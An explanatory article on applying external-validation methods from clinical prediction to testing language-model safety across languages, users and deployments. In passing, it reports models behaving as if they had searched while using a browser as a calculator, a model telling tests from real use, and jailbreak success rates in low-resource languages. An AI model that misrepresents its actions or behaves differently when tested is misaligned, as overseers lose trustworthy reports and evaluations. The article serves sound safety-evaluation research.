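# Testing whether AI safety behavior transfers across languages, cultures and deployments with external validation methods from clinical prediction

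## External validation in medicine and the basic terms

External validation means testing a predictive model on data from outside its development, without changing the model first. Medical statisticians developed the methods because risk models that look accurate in the hospital where they were developed often do worse in other hospitals. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have a similar problem. They train a model to refuse dangerous requests, be honest and avoid harm, and they usually check the result in English conversation. People then use the same model in Yoruba or Thai, in a bank's customer service, or as an agent that reads email and runs code. Whether the safe behavior carries over to these uses has to be tested, and medical statisticians have worked on this kind of question for much longer than AI developers have.

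### Clinical prediction models

A clinical prediction model takes several facts about a patient and returns a probability, either that the patient has a disease now or that some event will happen later. Many of these models are logistic regressions. A logistic regression has an intercept (β0) and a coefficient (β1, β2 and so on) for each predictor (X1, X2 and so on), and it works in two steps:

LP = β0 + β1X1 + β2X2 + … + βkXk

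p = exp(LP) / (1 + exp(LP))

The linear predictor, LP, is the patient's total on the log-odds scale, which has no upper or lower limit. The second line converts that total into a probability between 0 and 1.

*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) gives a real example, a model that predicts the risk of dying within 30 days of a heart attack. Its intercept is −4.365. Low blood pressure adds 1.386 to the linear predictor (LP), a fast heart rate adds 0.652 and an earlier heart attack adds 0.685. The model also has terms for age, sex, chronic high blood pressure, heart function and the electrocardiogram. A 70-year-old man whose electrocardiogram shows the typical change (ST elevation) in four leads, and who has none of the other conditions, has an LP of about −3.48 and a risk of 3.0%. If he also had low blood pressure, his LP would be −2.09 and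 his risk 11.0%.

What follows also applies to more complex models. Riley and colleagues set the same minimum steps for neural networks, whose inner workings are too long to write out on a page.

### Internal and external validation

A prediction model nearly always performs best on the data used to build it, because it partly fits chance patterns in those data. Statisticians call this overfitting. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, showed how large the effect can be using records from CRASH-2, a trial in trauma patients. They built models from samples of different sizes, using four real predictors of death and ten variables of random noise. They then scored each model on the sample used to build it with the c-statistic, a measure of ranking on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model built on all 20,207 patients scored 0.815,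 while models built on small samples scored anywhere from 0.7 to just under 1.

Internal validation corrects for this optimism using the development data themselves. The researcher holds some patients back, or repeatedly resamples the data and rebuilds the model, to estimate how well the model would perform on more patients of the same kind. External validation uses patients from another place or a later period, and Riley and colleagues distinguish two aims for it. Reproducibility studies test whether the model still works in a population and setting much like the original. Transportability studies test it somewhere deliberately different, such as in hospital care after development in general practice, where the mix of patients and the effects of the predictors may both change.

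They divide an external validation study into five steps:

1. Obtain a suitable dataset. It has to represent the people and the setting for which the model is meant, and to record the predictors as they stand at the moment of use. UK Biobank, a large research cohort, took in only people aged 40 to 69, so a test on it leaves open how a model does with anyone younger or older.
2. Apply the model to every patient exactly as its developers specified it. Refitting the coefficients at this point would produce a different model.
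3. Compare the predictions with what happened, in terms of overall fit, calibration and discrimination.
4. Work out whether decisions that follow the model would do more good than harm, for which the usual measure is net benefit.
5. Report all the measures with their confidence intervals. TRIPOD, a reporting guideline, lists what readers need.

### Discrimination and calibration

Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients by risk. The c-statistic measures it as the probability that, given one randomly chosen patient who died and one who survived, the model assigned the higher risk to the one who died. A model with a c-statistic of 0.81 ranks about 81 of every 100 such pairs correctly. Machine learning papers usually report the same quantity as the AUC or AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The c-statistic depends only on the order of the predicted risks,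 so halving all of them would not change it.

Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed event rates. The observed-to-expected ratio (O/E) divides the number of events that occurred by the number predicted. If 100 patients each have a predicted 10% risk of death, the predicted number of deaths is 10, and 13 deaths give a ratio of 1.3. Calibration-in-the-large measures the same discrepancy on the log-odds scale. It is the amount that must be added to every patient's linear predictor (LP) to make the average predicted risk match the observed rate. Its ideal value is 0, and in this example it is about 0.30.

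The calibration slope describes the spread of the predictions. To find it, the researcher fits the observed outcomes to the model's own linear predictor:

log-odds of the event = a + b × LP

The slope is b, and its ideal value is 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. Suppose b is 0.5 and a is 0. Then 75% of patients with a predicted risk of 90% have the event, as do 25% of those with a predicted risk of 10%. Overfitting typically produces a slope below 1. In *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission*, a study of four COVID-19 models in low- and middle-income countries, all four slopes were below 1, ranging from 0.37 to 0.85.

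A model can do well on one of these measures and poorly on another, as three published validations show. Two are worked examples from Riley and colleagues. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) discusses the third, which pooled results from 24 cohorts for a model of COVID-19 deaths.

| Model | c-statistic | O/E | Calibration slope | Source |
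|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal value | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| Death within 30 days of a heart attack | 0.81 | 1.01 | 0.72 | Riley and colleagues |
| Breast cancer recurrence within five years | 0.67 | 1.27 | 1.10 | Riley and colleagues |
| Death in hospital from COVID-19 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.50 | Van Calster and colleagues |

The heart-attack model predicts the total number of deaths almost exactly but overestimates the risk for patients with predicted risks above about 20%. The breast cancer model has a decent slope but underestimates the risk nearly everywhere. Anyone who looked at a single column would misjudge at least one of the models, which is why Riley and colleagues also want a plotted calibration curve. They add that miscalibration does not always matter. A doctor will probably treat a patient with a 40% risk of death much like one with a 60% risk, and the heart-attack model is accurate between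 5% and 10%, where differences in risk are more likely to change the treatment decision.

According to *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), researchers report discrimination more often than calibration. This is unfortunate because calibration usually worsens first when a model is used in a new setting.

### Why validation never finishes

Van Calster and colleagues argue that researchers should stop calling any model "externally valid". They reason that patient populations and measurements vary, and both change over time, so one good result describes only one place and period.

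Populations differ even between hospitals with the same admission rules. In a study of ovarian tumors at 17 centers in seven countries, 26% of patients at specialist cancer centers had a malignant tumor, compared with 10% elsewhere, and every model tested had a higher c-statistic at the cancer centers. The spread of patients matters as much as the average, because patients who resemble each other are harder to rank. Across 104 models for cardiovascular disease, the median c-statistic fell from 0.76 in development to 0.64 in outside data. Adjusting for differences in the patients raised it to 0.68, so about a third of the apparent failure came from the case mix (the make-up of the cases) rather than from faults in the models.

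Measurement causes problems that are harder to see. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) describes a neural network trained on 17,587 hip X-rays. It detected fractures in held-out X-rays with a c-statistic of 0.78. When the researchers matched test patients with and without fractures on age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls, the c-statistic fell to 0.67. When they also matched on hospital factors, including the scanner model and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority, it fell to 0.52, no better than chance.

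The explanation is that X-rays also contain information about the patient and the hospital. A network could identify the scanner model from the image with a c-statistic of 1.00, and most of the patient and hospital variables were associated with fracture in these data. The fracture detector had apparently learned which patients get which scan. That works until the model is used at a hospital with different scanners or different habits of ordering scans. Not every image model has this weakness. An earlier fracture detector kept a c-statistic of 0.99 when Badgeley and colleagues tested it with the same kind of matching, although they had fewer variables to match on.

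Human measurement also varies. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study in which seven expert radiologists checked 100 chest X-rays for signs of pneumonia and all agreed on 52 of them.

A model's predictions can also become less accurate more gradually, over time. EuroSCORE predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery, and researchers tracked its performance across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, 4.1% of patients died, compared with a predicted 5.6%. By the end, 2.8% died, compared with a predicted 7.6%, so the O/E ratio had roughly halved, from 0.73 to 0.37. The c-statistic showed no steady decline. A successful model can even make its own predictions less accurate, because if doctors act on them and save patients, the predicted deaths do not happen.

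Van Calster and colleagues recommend validating a model at many sites, testing it locally before each new introduction, and monitoring and updating it afterwards. Averages over many sites are not enough by themselves. For the COVID-19 model in the table, the 95% prediction interval, the range in which a new site's result should fall, ran from 0.63 to 0.87 for the c-statistic and from 0.23 to 1.89 for O/E. A hospital about to adopt the model could not have known whether it would predict far too many deaths there or far too few.

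### The Epic sepsis model

In sepsis, the body's extreme reaction to an infection damages its organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, whose software runs in more than half of US hospitals, sold a model that scored every inpatient's risk of sepsis at short intervals and alerted staff when the score was high. Hundreds of hospitals had started using it before Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation in 2021.

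They used the scores that the model had calculated every 15 minutes for all adults admitted to the university's own hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019, a total of 27,697 people with 38,455 hospital stays. They defined sepsis differently from Epic, counting a stay if it met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or if it had a diagnosis code for sepsis together with signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction within six hours of each other. They excluded scores calculated after a clinician had intervened. By this definition, sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%.

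Epic had reported a c-statistic between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model, but Singh and colleagues found 0.63 and poor calibration. At an alert threshold of 6, the model raised alarms in 18% of hospital stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight flagged patients to find one case. The model was meant to catch patients whom clinicians would not otherwise treat in time, but it flagged only 183 such patients with sepsis.

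Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study. The choice of alert threshold cannot explain the gap in the c-statistic, though, because the c-statistic does not depend on a threshold. Singh explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that Epic had answered a different question. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which differ between hospitals, and had dated its onset from the moment a clinician intervened, so the model had learned to predict which cases of sepsis doctors would recognize and when.

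Later work supports him on the timing. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a study of 77,000 patients in which the model's c-statistic was 0.87 with all its predictions included. It was 0.62 with only the predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 with only those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The definition of the outcome also matters, though perhaps less. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) scored the second version of Epic's model on the same 198,494 hospital encounters under three standard definitions of sepsis and got c-statistics of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94.

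That second version is much better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it at four US health systems after each had tuned it on its own patients, and found c-statistics from 0.82 to 0.92. But the score at which it caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could have had far too many alerts or far too few. Wong and colleagues still advise every hospital to run its own validation.

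### The language-model terms

A large language model first learns to continue text from an enormous collection of text. In safety training, which comes next, developers show the model examples of good answers and reward answers that people or other models rate highly, until it declines to help build a bomb but still helps with chemistry homework. A refusal is an answer that declines the request. Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a process.

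If a model gives harmful answers to 12 of 200 harmful requests, its unsafe-response rate is 6%. If it refuses 24 of 300 harmless requests, its over-refusal rate is 8%. The two rates should be read together, because a model that refused every request would have an unsafe-response rate of 0% but be useless. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's safety training, for instance by presenting a harmful request as a scene in a novel.

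Many deployments add a guard classifier, a separate model that scores each request or answer for harm and blocks whatever scores above a cut-off. This classifier most closely resembles the sepsis model because it produces a score for every case. The c-statistic therefore applies to it directly, and the calibration measures apply wherever the score is meant as a probability. The chat model itself usually answers or refuses without giving a score, and researchers mostly compare how often it does each across settings.

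A site, the counterpart of a hospital, is one combination of language, user population and deployment. English-speaking adults on a public chatbot are one site, and Swahili-speaking patients who use a clinic's messaging service are another. A fresh batch of requests from the public chatbot would test reproducibility, and a batch from the clinic would test transportability. The case mix also changes, because the two groups ask about different things, in different words, with different amounts at stake. Swahili also has much less text available for training than English, so a model has had less chance to learn it. Researchers call languages with little such text low-resource.

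Researchers also have to label each answer as safe or unsafe, honest or dishonest. When there are thousands of answers, they usually use a second language model, called the judge, to do this. The judge determines which answers count as unsafe, just as the definition of sepsis determined which patients counted as having sepsis in Michigan. If it labels Swahili answers less accurately than English ones, a difference between the two sites may come from the judge rather than the model under test.

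## Stating which behavior is to be validated, and for which site

Nobody can test the statement "the model is safe in Swahili" until it specifies which version of the model it covers, what counts as safe, who the users are, who labels the answers, and how much worse than English is acceptable. Vij and 45 co-authors (2026) describe a joint exercise in which government representatives from Singapore, Japan, Kenya, the UK and elsewhere tested two open-weight models (models that anyone can download) in ten languages, including Swahili. The Swahili results apply to those two models and those prompts. A clinic in Mombasa that uses a third model, with its own instructions, for patients who mix Swahili and English would still not know how its own service performs.

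### Writing a testable claim

A study's estimand is the exact quantity it sets out to estimate. *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling* (Alpers and Westphal, 2026) lists six things that define the estimand for a prediction model. The prediction task, the model (with anything it is compared to) and the performance measures stay fixed between development and use, while the setting, the patients and the technical requirements can differ. Researchers often don't state specifically what kind of transfer they are testing. Of 90 papers from 2021 that appeared to report an external validation, 50 did so, 23 were vague, and 17 only discussed external validation as future work.

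For a language model, the claim might look like this:

| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Behavior | The model does not give harmful answers to harmful requests about medicines |
| Site | Swahili text messages to a clinic, with the exact model version and operator's instructions that the clinic uses |
| Users | Adult patients and relatives who care for them |
| Outcome | Two Swahili-speaking clinicians, following a written guideline, both label the answer harmful; one answer per request |
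| Comparison | The same model's unsafe-response rate in English public chat, 3% |
| Tolerated difference | 2 percentage points, so a rate of up to 5% |

Over-refusal needs a second claim with its own tolerated difference.

The claim should include who the users are. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) argues that safety depends on who uses a system and for what purpose, while most evaluations test isolated prompts without that context. An answer about the largest safe dose of a painkiller may be fine for a nurse and dangerous for someone considering suicide.

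The exact version of the model matters too. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026) compared medical answers in English and Hausa, a major West African language. All six models tested were competent in English, and a frontier model also followed the medical guidelines in Hausa. The problem was with the kind of model that clinics with few resources can run. These models are often quantized, meaning that their numbers are stored at lower precision to fit cheaper hardware. The paper aptly calls an English safety claim for such a model "not false so much as inapplicable". However, the study covers only 128 responses, and its two scorers spoke Hausa but had no clinical qualification, so it gives little evidence of how large the problem is.

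The tolerated difference also needs a scale. A rise from 3% to 6% is 3 percentage points, or a doubling. A rise from 1 to 20 harmful answers per 100,000 is only 0.019 percentage points but a twentyfold increase. Percentage points suit common, moderate harms, while a ratio or a separate upper limit suits rare and serious ones. Whoever writes the claim should choose the scale before seeing the results, since afterwards they could easily pick one that makes the difference look small.

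It also helps to decide in advance what happens if the claim fails. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) propose in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that institutions write a "Validity Case" for each claim they rely on, stating the evidence, assumptions and permitted uses. If the evidence falls short, the institution narrows the use, collects more evidence, withdraws the claim or reconsiders the decisions that the claim has affected. The clinic could, for instance, restrict its service to booking appointments.

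### Targeted validation

Targeted validation means testing a model in the population and setting where someone intends to use it. *Targeted validation* (Sperrin, Riley and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term because researchers often validate models on whatever data they can get. Its example is T-MACS, a model that predicts heart attacks in emergency patients with chest pain. The model's developers built it with data from one Manchester hospital and validated it in others nearby. That gives a Manchester hospital the evidence it needs, but a London hospital needs a new validation. Another team's study of T-MACS in Australia and New Zealand is valuable there but offers little evidence for use in Britain. Sperrin and colleagues conclude that a model can only be "valid for" a named population and setting.

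Stating the intended site sometimes reduces the testing needed. If the development dataset is large and already represents the intended users, careful internal validation may be enough. For example, a developer who already tests safety on a representative sample of English public chat would learn little more about that site from another English benchmark.

When nobody can get data from the intended site, Sperrin and colleagues recommend describing the "validation gap", the difference between the people tested and the people who will use the model. They also recommend stating what would have to be true for the results to apply at the intended site, and reweighting the tested cases where possible. There is always some gap in time, because the model is used after it is validated.

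The requests in public safety benchmarks often differ widely from the messages users send. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared two popular sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real messages from a public log of chatbot conversations. On one measure of textual similarity, the benchmark requests scored 0.18 against each other but only 0.057 against the real messages. The log mostly records ordinary use, so the benchmarks might still resemble real attacks. But a model could pass both benchmarks and we would still know little about how it behaves with ordinary users.

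### Three mappings from clinical prediction

A guard classifier's score is a prediction in the full sense, because people can check it against whether the message was harmful. Machine learning researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They group messages by score, find the gap in each group between the average score and the share of harmful messages, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose 100 messages score about 0.9 and 70 are harmful, while 300 score about 0.1 and 30 are harmful. The gaps are 20 and 0 percentage points, so the error is 5 percentage points.

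Current classifiers do worse than that. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports average errors over seven test sets for ten existing guard classifiers, ranging from 9.5 points for a version of Llama Guard to 25.8 for a small version of Granite Guardian. The direction of the error also matters. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that nine earlier classifiers tended to be overconfident and were badly miscalibrated under jailbreak attacks.

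A refusal is a yes-or-no decision, like a doctor's decision to treat. Sensitivity is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and specificity is the share of harmless requests that it does not refuse. An over-refusal rate of 8% is therefore a specificity of 92%. The unsafe-response rate can't be calculated from sensitivity in the same way, because a model can handle a harmful request safely without refusing it. If it refuses 170 of 200 harmful requests, gives safe advice in reply to 18 and gives harmful answers to 12, its sensitivity is 85% but its unsafe-response rate is 6%. Researchers should therefore report both sensitivity and the unsafe-response rate.

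A full c-statistic or calibration curve requires a score, but sensitivity and specificity together still help explain a change without one. If sensitivity rises from 85% to 92% at a new site while specificity falls from 92% to 80%, the model may simply refuse more readily there. If both fall, the model is worse there at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

The proportion of harmful requests in the traffic also affects how often a refusal is a mistake. If 1% of 10,000 requests are harmful, a model with a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 92% refuses 94 harmful requests and 792 harmless ones, so 89% of its refusals are mistakes. If 10% are harmful, 43% of the same model's refusals are mistakes.

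The last mapping treats the developer's English result as a forecast for the new site. Suppose the unsafe-response rate was 3% in English and the clinic tests 500 harmful requests in Swahili. The forecast is 15 harmful answers. If the clinic finds 30, or 6%, the observed-to-expected ratio is 30/15 = 2. On the log-odds scale, the calibration-in-the-large is

ln(0.06/0.94) − ln(0.03/0.97) ≈ 0.72.

If every request gets the same forecast, the calibration slope can't be calculated, because the forecasts don't vary. Using English results for each topic would add some variation, and would also show whether the doubling came from one topic or all of them.

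Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, applied this approach at OpenAI to new models rather than new languages. They took real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the unreleased model write the next answer. A grading model counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehavior. After release, they ran the same grader on real traffic and compared the rates.

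Over 60 comparisons, predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and observed 35.2, about 21 times as many. On average, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that rates would stay as they were with the previous model. Where rates had changed by at least half, the forecasts did better than that assumption in 8 of 11 categories.

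Their results also support targeted validation. The average error was a factor of 2.44 when they started from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and 1.75 when they started from recent ChatGPT conversations. Most of the largest errors, however, came from differences between the simulated software environment and the real one, so a test should match the deployment as well as the users.

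### Where the analogy fails

Unlike patients, who do not adjust their blood pressure to get past a risk model, users rephrase requests after a refusal, and some share the wording that worked. The case mix at a site therefore depends partly on the AI model. Independent cases are also harder to count. Kaur points out that an expert who tries a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the last answer, has run only one trial.

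Death is also easier to record than harm, because doctors usually agree on whether a patient died. Whether an answer is harmful is a human judgment, and a stricter scoring rule gives a higher rate of harmful answers for the same model. Medicine has a milder version of this problem, for example in the competing definitions of sepsis.

A bigger difference is that a sepsis model predicts something that happens in a patient's body, whereas a chat model produces the outcome. If the unsafe-response rate doubles in Swahili, the mistaken forecast was the developer's, because the model made no prediction. The nearest clinical parallel is treatment prompted by a model's warning, which Alpers and Westphal call an interfering event.

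Unlike a patient's heart, a model that produces the outcome may also behave differently during a test. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort its own conversations into tests and real use. It labeled at least 98.9% of conversations from each kind of conventional evaluation as tests, but only 5.4% of real ones. The model can therefore tell them apart, though it may not always act on the difference. This ability makes a good test result weaker evidence of how the model behaves in real use.

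Language models can also give different answers to the same request. Kaur discusses a report on Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, in which 4 of 328 prompts (1.2%) led to at least one answer judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers sampled five answers per prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful, so the rate per answer could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 1.2%. The rate per answer is the one that matters for deployment, because users receive individual answers. A claim therefore has to state whether its rate is per prompt or per answer.

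Finally, average scores are a poor guide to rare and severe harms. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 100 requests has only a 0.5% chance of giving none in 520 independent test prompts. If the rate is one in 1,000, the chance rises to 59%. If it is one in 100,000, there is a 37% chance of seeing no harmful answer even in 100,000 prompts.

### The worst-case objection

Someone who works in computer security might conclude that only worst-case testing matters, because attackers search for one wording that produces an unsafe response and then reuse it. If such a wording exists, it makes little difference whether the average unsafe-response rate is 3% or 6%, and a representative sample of a clinic's messages will probably never contain that wording.

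This is right about harms for which a single success would be a catastrophe. No average from ordinary traffic should settle whether a model will help someone make a biological weapon. But representative testing is still useful, because worst-case tests are poor at predicting what happens in ordinary use. Williams and colleagues tested how well OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that had previously led to misbehavior, predicted whether a type of disallowed content would become more or less common after a release. Where the rate changed by at least half, these prompts predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time, little better than chance. Simulated ordinary use did so 92% of the time. Patients who receive wrong doses or can't get an answer to a harmless question are mostly not attackers, and what matters for them is how often these failures happen.

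Worst-case results also need validation at a new site. Kaur shows that the value of a failed attack depends on how well the attack separates unsafe models from acceptable ones. Suppose a team would break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails to break a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If the team would instead break 85% of acceptable models, a failure lowers those odds by a factor of only 1.5. Kaur recommends measuring a team's success on a reference model already known to be capable of the harm. This check is especially useful in Swahili, because attackers who write the language badly may fail even against an unsafe model.

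### Relatedness and the membership model

A good result at a new site means more if the site is very different from the old one. Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2014), in *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation*, proposed measuring this difference, which they call relatedness, before interpreting performance. Their main tool is a membership model, which predicts whether a case comes from the development data or the new site:

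log-odds(new site) = γ0 + γ1X1 + … + γkXk + γk+1Y

The X terms are the predictors and Y is the outcome. If the c-statistic is near 0.5, the two groups are almost indistinguishable, so the validation tests reproducibility. If it is near 1, the groups differ greatly, so the validation tests transportability.

de Winkel, Maas and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome*, applied this to 11,931 patients with bleeding around the brain, drawn from 14 studies. They left out one study at a time, built the model on the rest and tested it on the study left out. Four of the results show how to read the two c-statistics together:

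| Study left out | Membership model | Prediction model | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASH | 0.62 | 0.76 | Similar patients, good ranking: the result reproduces |
| Leeds | 0.69 | 0.66 | Fairly similar patients, weak ranking: difference in patients is a poor explanation |
| SHOP | 0.78 | 0.84 | Different patients, good ranking: evidence of transportability |
| IMASH | 0.79 | 0.52 | Different patients, ranking near chance: the model did not transport |

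de Winkel and colleagues describe Leeds as the one exception to generally satisfactory performance, but IMASH looks like a clearer failure. Leeds had only 117 patients, and the 95% confidence interval for its c-statistic ran from 0.52 to 0.79.

The c-statistic can also stay the same when a model no longer fits the new population. Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, simulated a population in which patients varied more, making them easier to rank, but the predictors had weaker effects. The c-statistic stayed at 0.92, although a correct model would have reached 0.96. When they made the patients less varied and kept the predictor effects the same, the c-statistic fell to 0.88, although the model was still correct.

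A membership model that sees the raw text of language-model conversations will separate English from Swahili perfectly, which is uninformative. More useful features are the conversation's topic, severity, apparent purpose and length, coded the same way for both languages. GPT-5.2 in effect acted as a membership model when it sorted evaluations from real conversations. Its yes-or-no labels correspond to a c-statistic of about 0.97, so those evaluations were only distantly related to real use.

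One number for a whole site can hide a lot of variation within it. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) uses neural networks to estimate how similar each new patient is to the development data. In several settings where overall performance looked poor, the clinical prediction model did as well for some subgroups as it had in internal validation. Similarly, a Swahili site could include programming questions that an AI model handles as it does in English and questions about local herbal medicines that it handles differently.

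### Six surgical cohorts

*Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether calibration gets worse as populations diverge. The study used records from six hospitals in the United States, Europe and Japan, covering patients who had surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. It analyzed patients who had surgery alone separately from those who also had chemotherapy, with five hospitals in each group. Within each group, the researchers built models at each hospital and tested them at the other four.

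The researchers calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, for each pair of hospitals, using patients' characteristics and outcomes together. They measured calibration as the average absolute gap between predicted and observed risk. Pairs with larger divergence tended to have larger gaps, with a rank correlation of 0.61 for surgery alone and 0.74 for surgery with chemotherapy, where 1 would mean the two orderings matched exactly.

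The surgery-only models from Johns Hopkins in Baltimore had an average gap below 10 percentage points in Rotterdam and Yokohama but nearly 35 in Graz, Austria. About 22% of the Johns Hopkins patients were alive without a recurrence after five years, compared with 25% in Rotterdam, 24% in Yokohama and 62% in Graz. Researchers who had tested the models only in Rotterdam and Yokohama could easily have concluded that they worked everywhere.

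The finding follows partly from the method, because the divergence includes the outcome, and a model from a hospital with many recurrences will predict too many at a hospital with few. The difference in five-year outcomes alone correlated with calibration about as strongly as the full divergence did (0.80 and 0.74). The 20 hospital pairs in each group also reuse the same five hospitals, so they provide less evidence than 20 independent comparisons would.

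A developer planning to validate a language model can't know the unsafe-response rate at a new site until someone tests there, so it can judge relatedness only from the requests, the users and the deployment. The Johns Hopkins example is still a reason to include distant sites. If a developer finds the same rates in French and German public chat as in English, it may have learned only that those sites resemble the English one.

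## Building a test set for a new site and choosing its size

A developer that wants to test a distant site, such as the clinic that answers patients in Swahili, needs harmful and harmless requests in Swahili but usually has a large set only in English. It can translate that set by machine, pay translators, adapt the translations to local life, ask native speakers to write new requests, or sample messages from real users. The choice matters because the unsafe-response rate depends on the requests as well as the language. If both change at once, the developer can't tell which caused a difference in the rate.

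### Translated prompts

Machine translation is the cheapest method. *SEALGuard* (2025) describes a set of 29,604 English prompts that Google Translate turned into nine Southeast Asian languages, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese. Every language gets the same requests, so the case mix stays fixed. However, the translations can be inaccurate, especially in low-resource languages. In *LinguaSafe*, Ning, Gu and colleagues (2025) examined samples of prompts translated by a language model and found errors in 71% of the Bengali ones and 36% of the Malay ones. Their standard was probably stricter than literal accuracy, since they also wanted the prompts to fit the local culture.

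Friedrich, Tedeschi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Lost in Translation*, used machine translation to build M-ALERT, a benchmark with about 15,000 prompts in each of English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. They first asked general language models to translate, but these sometimes answered the prompt instead. They then ran each prompt through three translation systems, kept the version that a quality-scoring program rated highest, and dropped the 0.2% of prompts for which no version scored above 0.5 out of 1. Picking the highest-scoring version raises the average score, so they also used a second program and human raters, who gave a subset of the translations an average of 0.95 out of 1. They chose these languages partly because good translation systems already exist for them, so we can't assume the method would work as well for a language like Swahili.

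Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, had native speakers translate instead. Their set, MultiJail, has only 315 prompts, 15 from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 300 from a collection of attacks on chatbots that Anthropic published. They sorted languages by their share of Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, and took three from each level:

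- Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese (more than 1% of the archive)
- Arabic, Korean and Thai (0.1% to 1%)
- Bengali, Swahili and Javanese (less than 0.1%)

A second group of native speakers checked some of the translations, with a target pass rate above 97%, though later researchers still found mistranslations.

To build XSafety, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *All Languages Matter*, took 200 prompts for each of 14 safety issues, translated them with Google Translate to cover ten languages, and paid professional translators to proofread everything twice. The translators changed 15.5% of the prompts in the first round and 3.4% in the second. The proofreading cost $3,000, or about 12 cents per translated prompt, so a developer has little excuse for skipping it in a widely spoken language.

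Thirteen of the 14 issues in XSafety come from a Chinese benchmark, so most of its English prompts are themselves translations. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a later benchmark, nonetheless describes XSafety as a translation of English prompts. The English prompts may also be worded slightly unnaturally, which matters to anyone who uses the English result as a baseline.

Wang and colleagues avoided the public datasets from OpenAI and Anthropic because models may have trained on them. MultiJail takes most of its prompts from one of those datasets, and *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still tested models on it more than two years after its release. If a model has trained on the test prompts, a good score is more like a prediction model's optimistic results on its own development data than like external validation.

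To see how much translation quality affects the result, Deng and colleagues tested the 2023 version of ChatGPT on both human and machine translations. The average unsafe-response rate across nine languages was 10.19% with human translations and 11.15% with machine translations. The difference is about 27 unsafe answers in 2,835 and may be due to chance, but the average could hide larger differences in single languages.

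Bad translation can also raise or lower the rate of unsafe answers. Odd wording might get past safety training, or it might cause the model to give a useless answer, which looks safe. Deng and colleagues saw something like the second effect when they added a jailbreak to their prompts. With the jailbreak in English, ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 81% of the non-English prompts. When they machine-translated the jailbreak as well, the rate fell to 59%, with the largest drops in low-resource languages. They suspect that the model no longer fully understood the instructions. They therefore labeled answers as safe, unsafe or invalid, and anyone testing a low-resource language should do the same.

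### Adapted, native and real prompts

Even a perfect translation of an American prompt about cheating on taxes is still about American taxes. *XL-SafetyBench* notes that translated sets inherit the harm structure of their English source. Cultural adaptation, also called transcreation, changes the details so that the request makes sense locally. Wang and colleagues did a little of this by removing prompts tied to China, such as one about migrants and crime in the Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou region, and asking the proofreaders to change wording that would not be harmful in the target culture.

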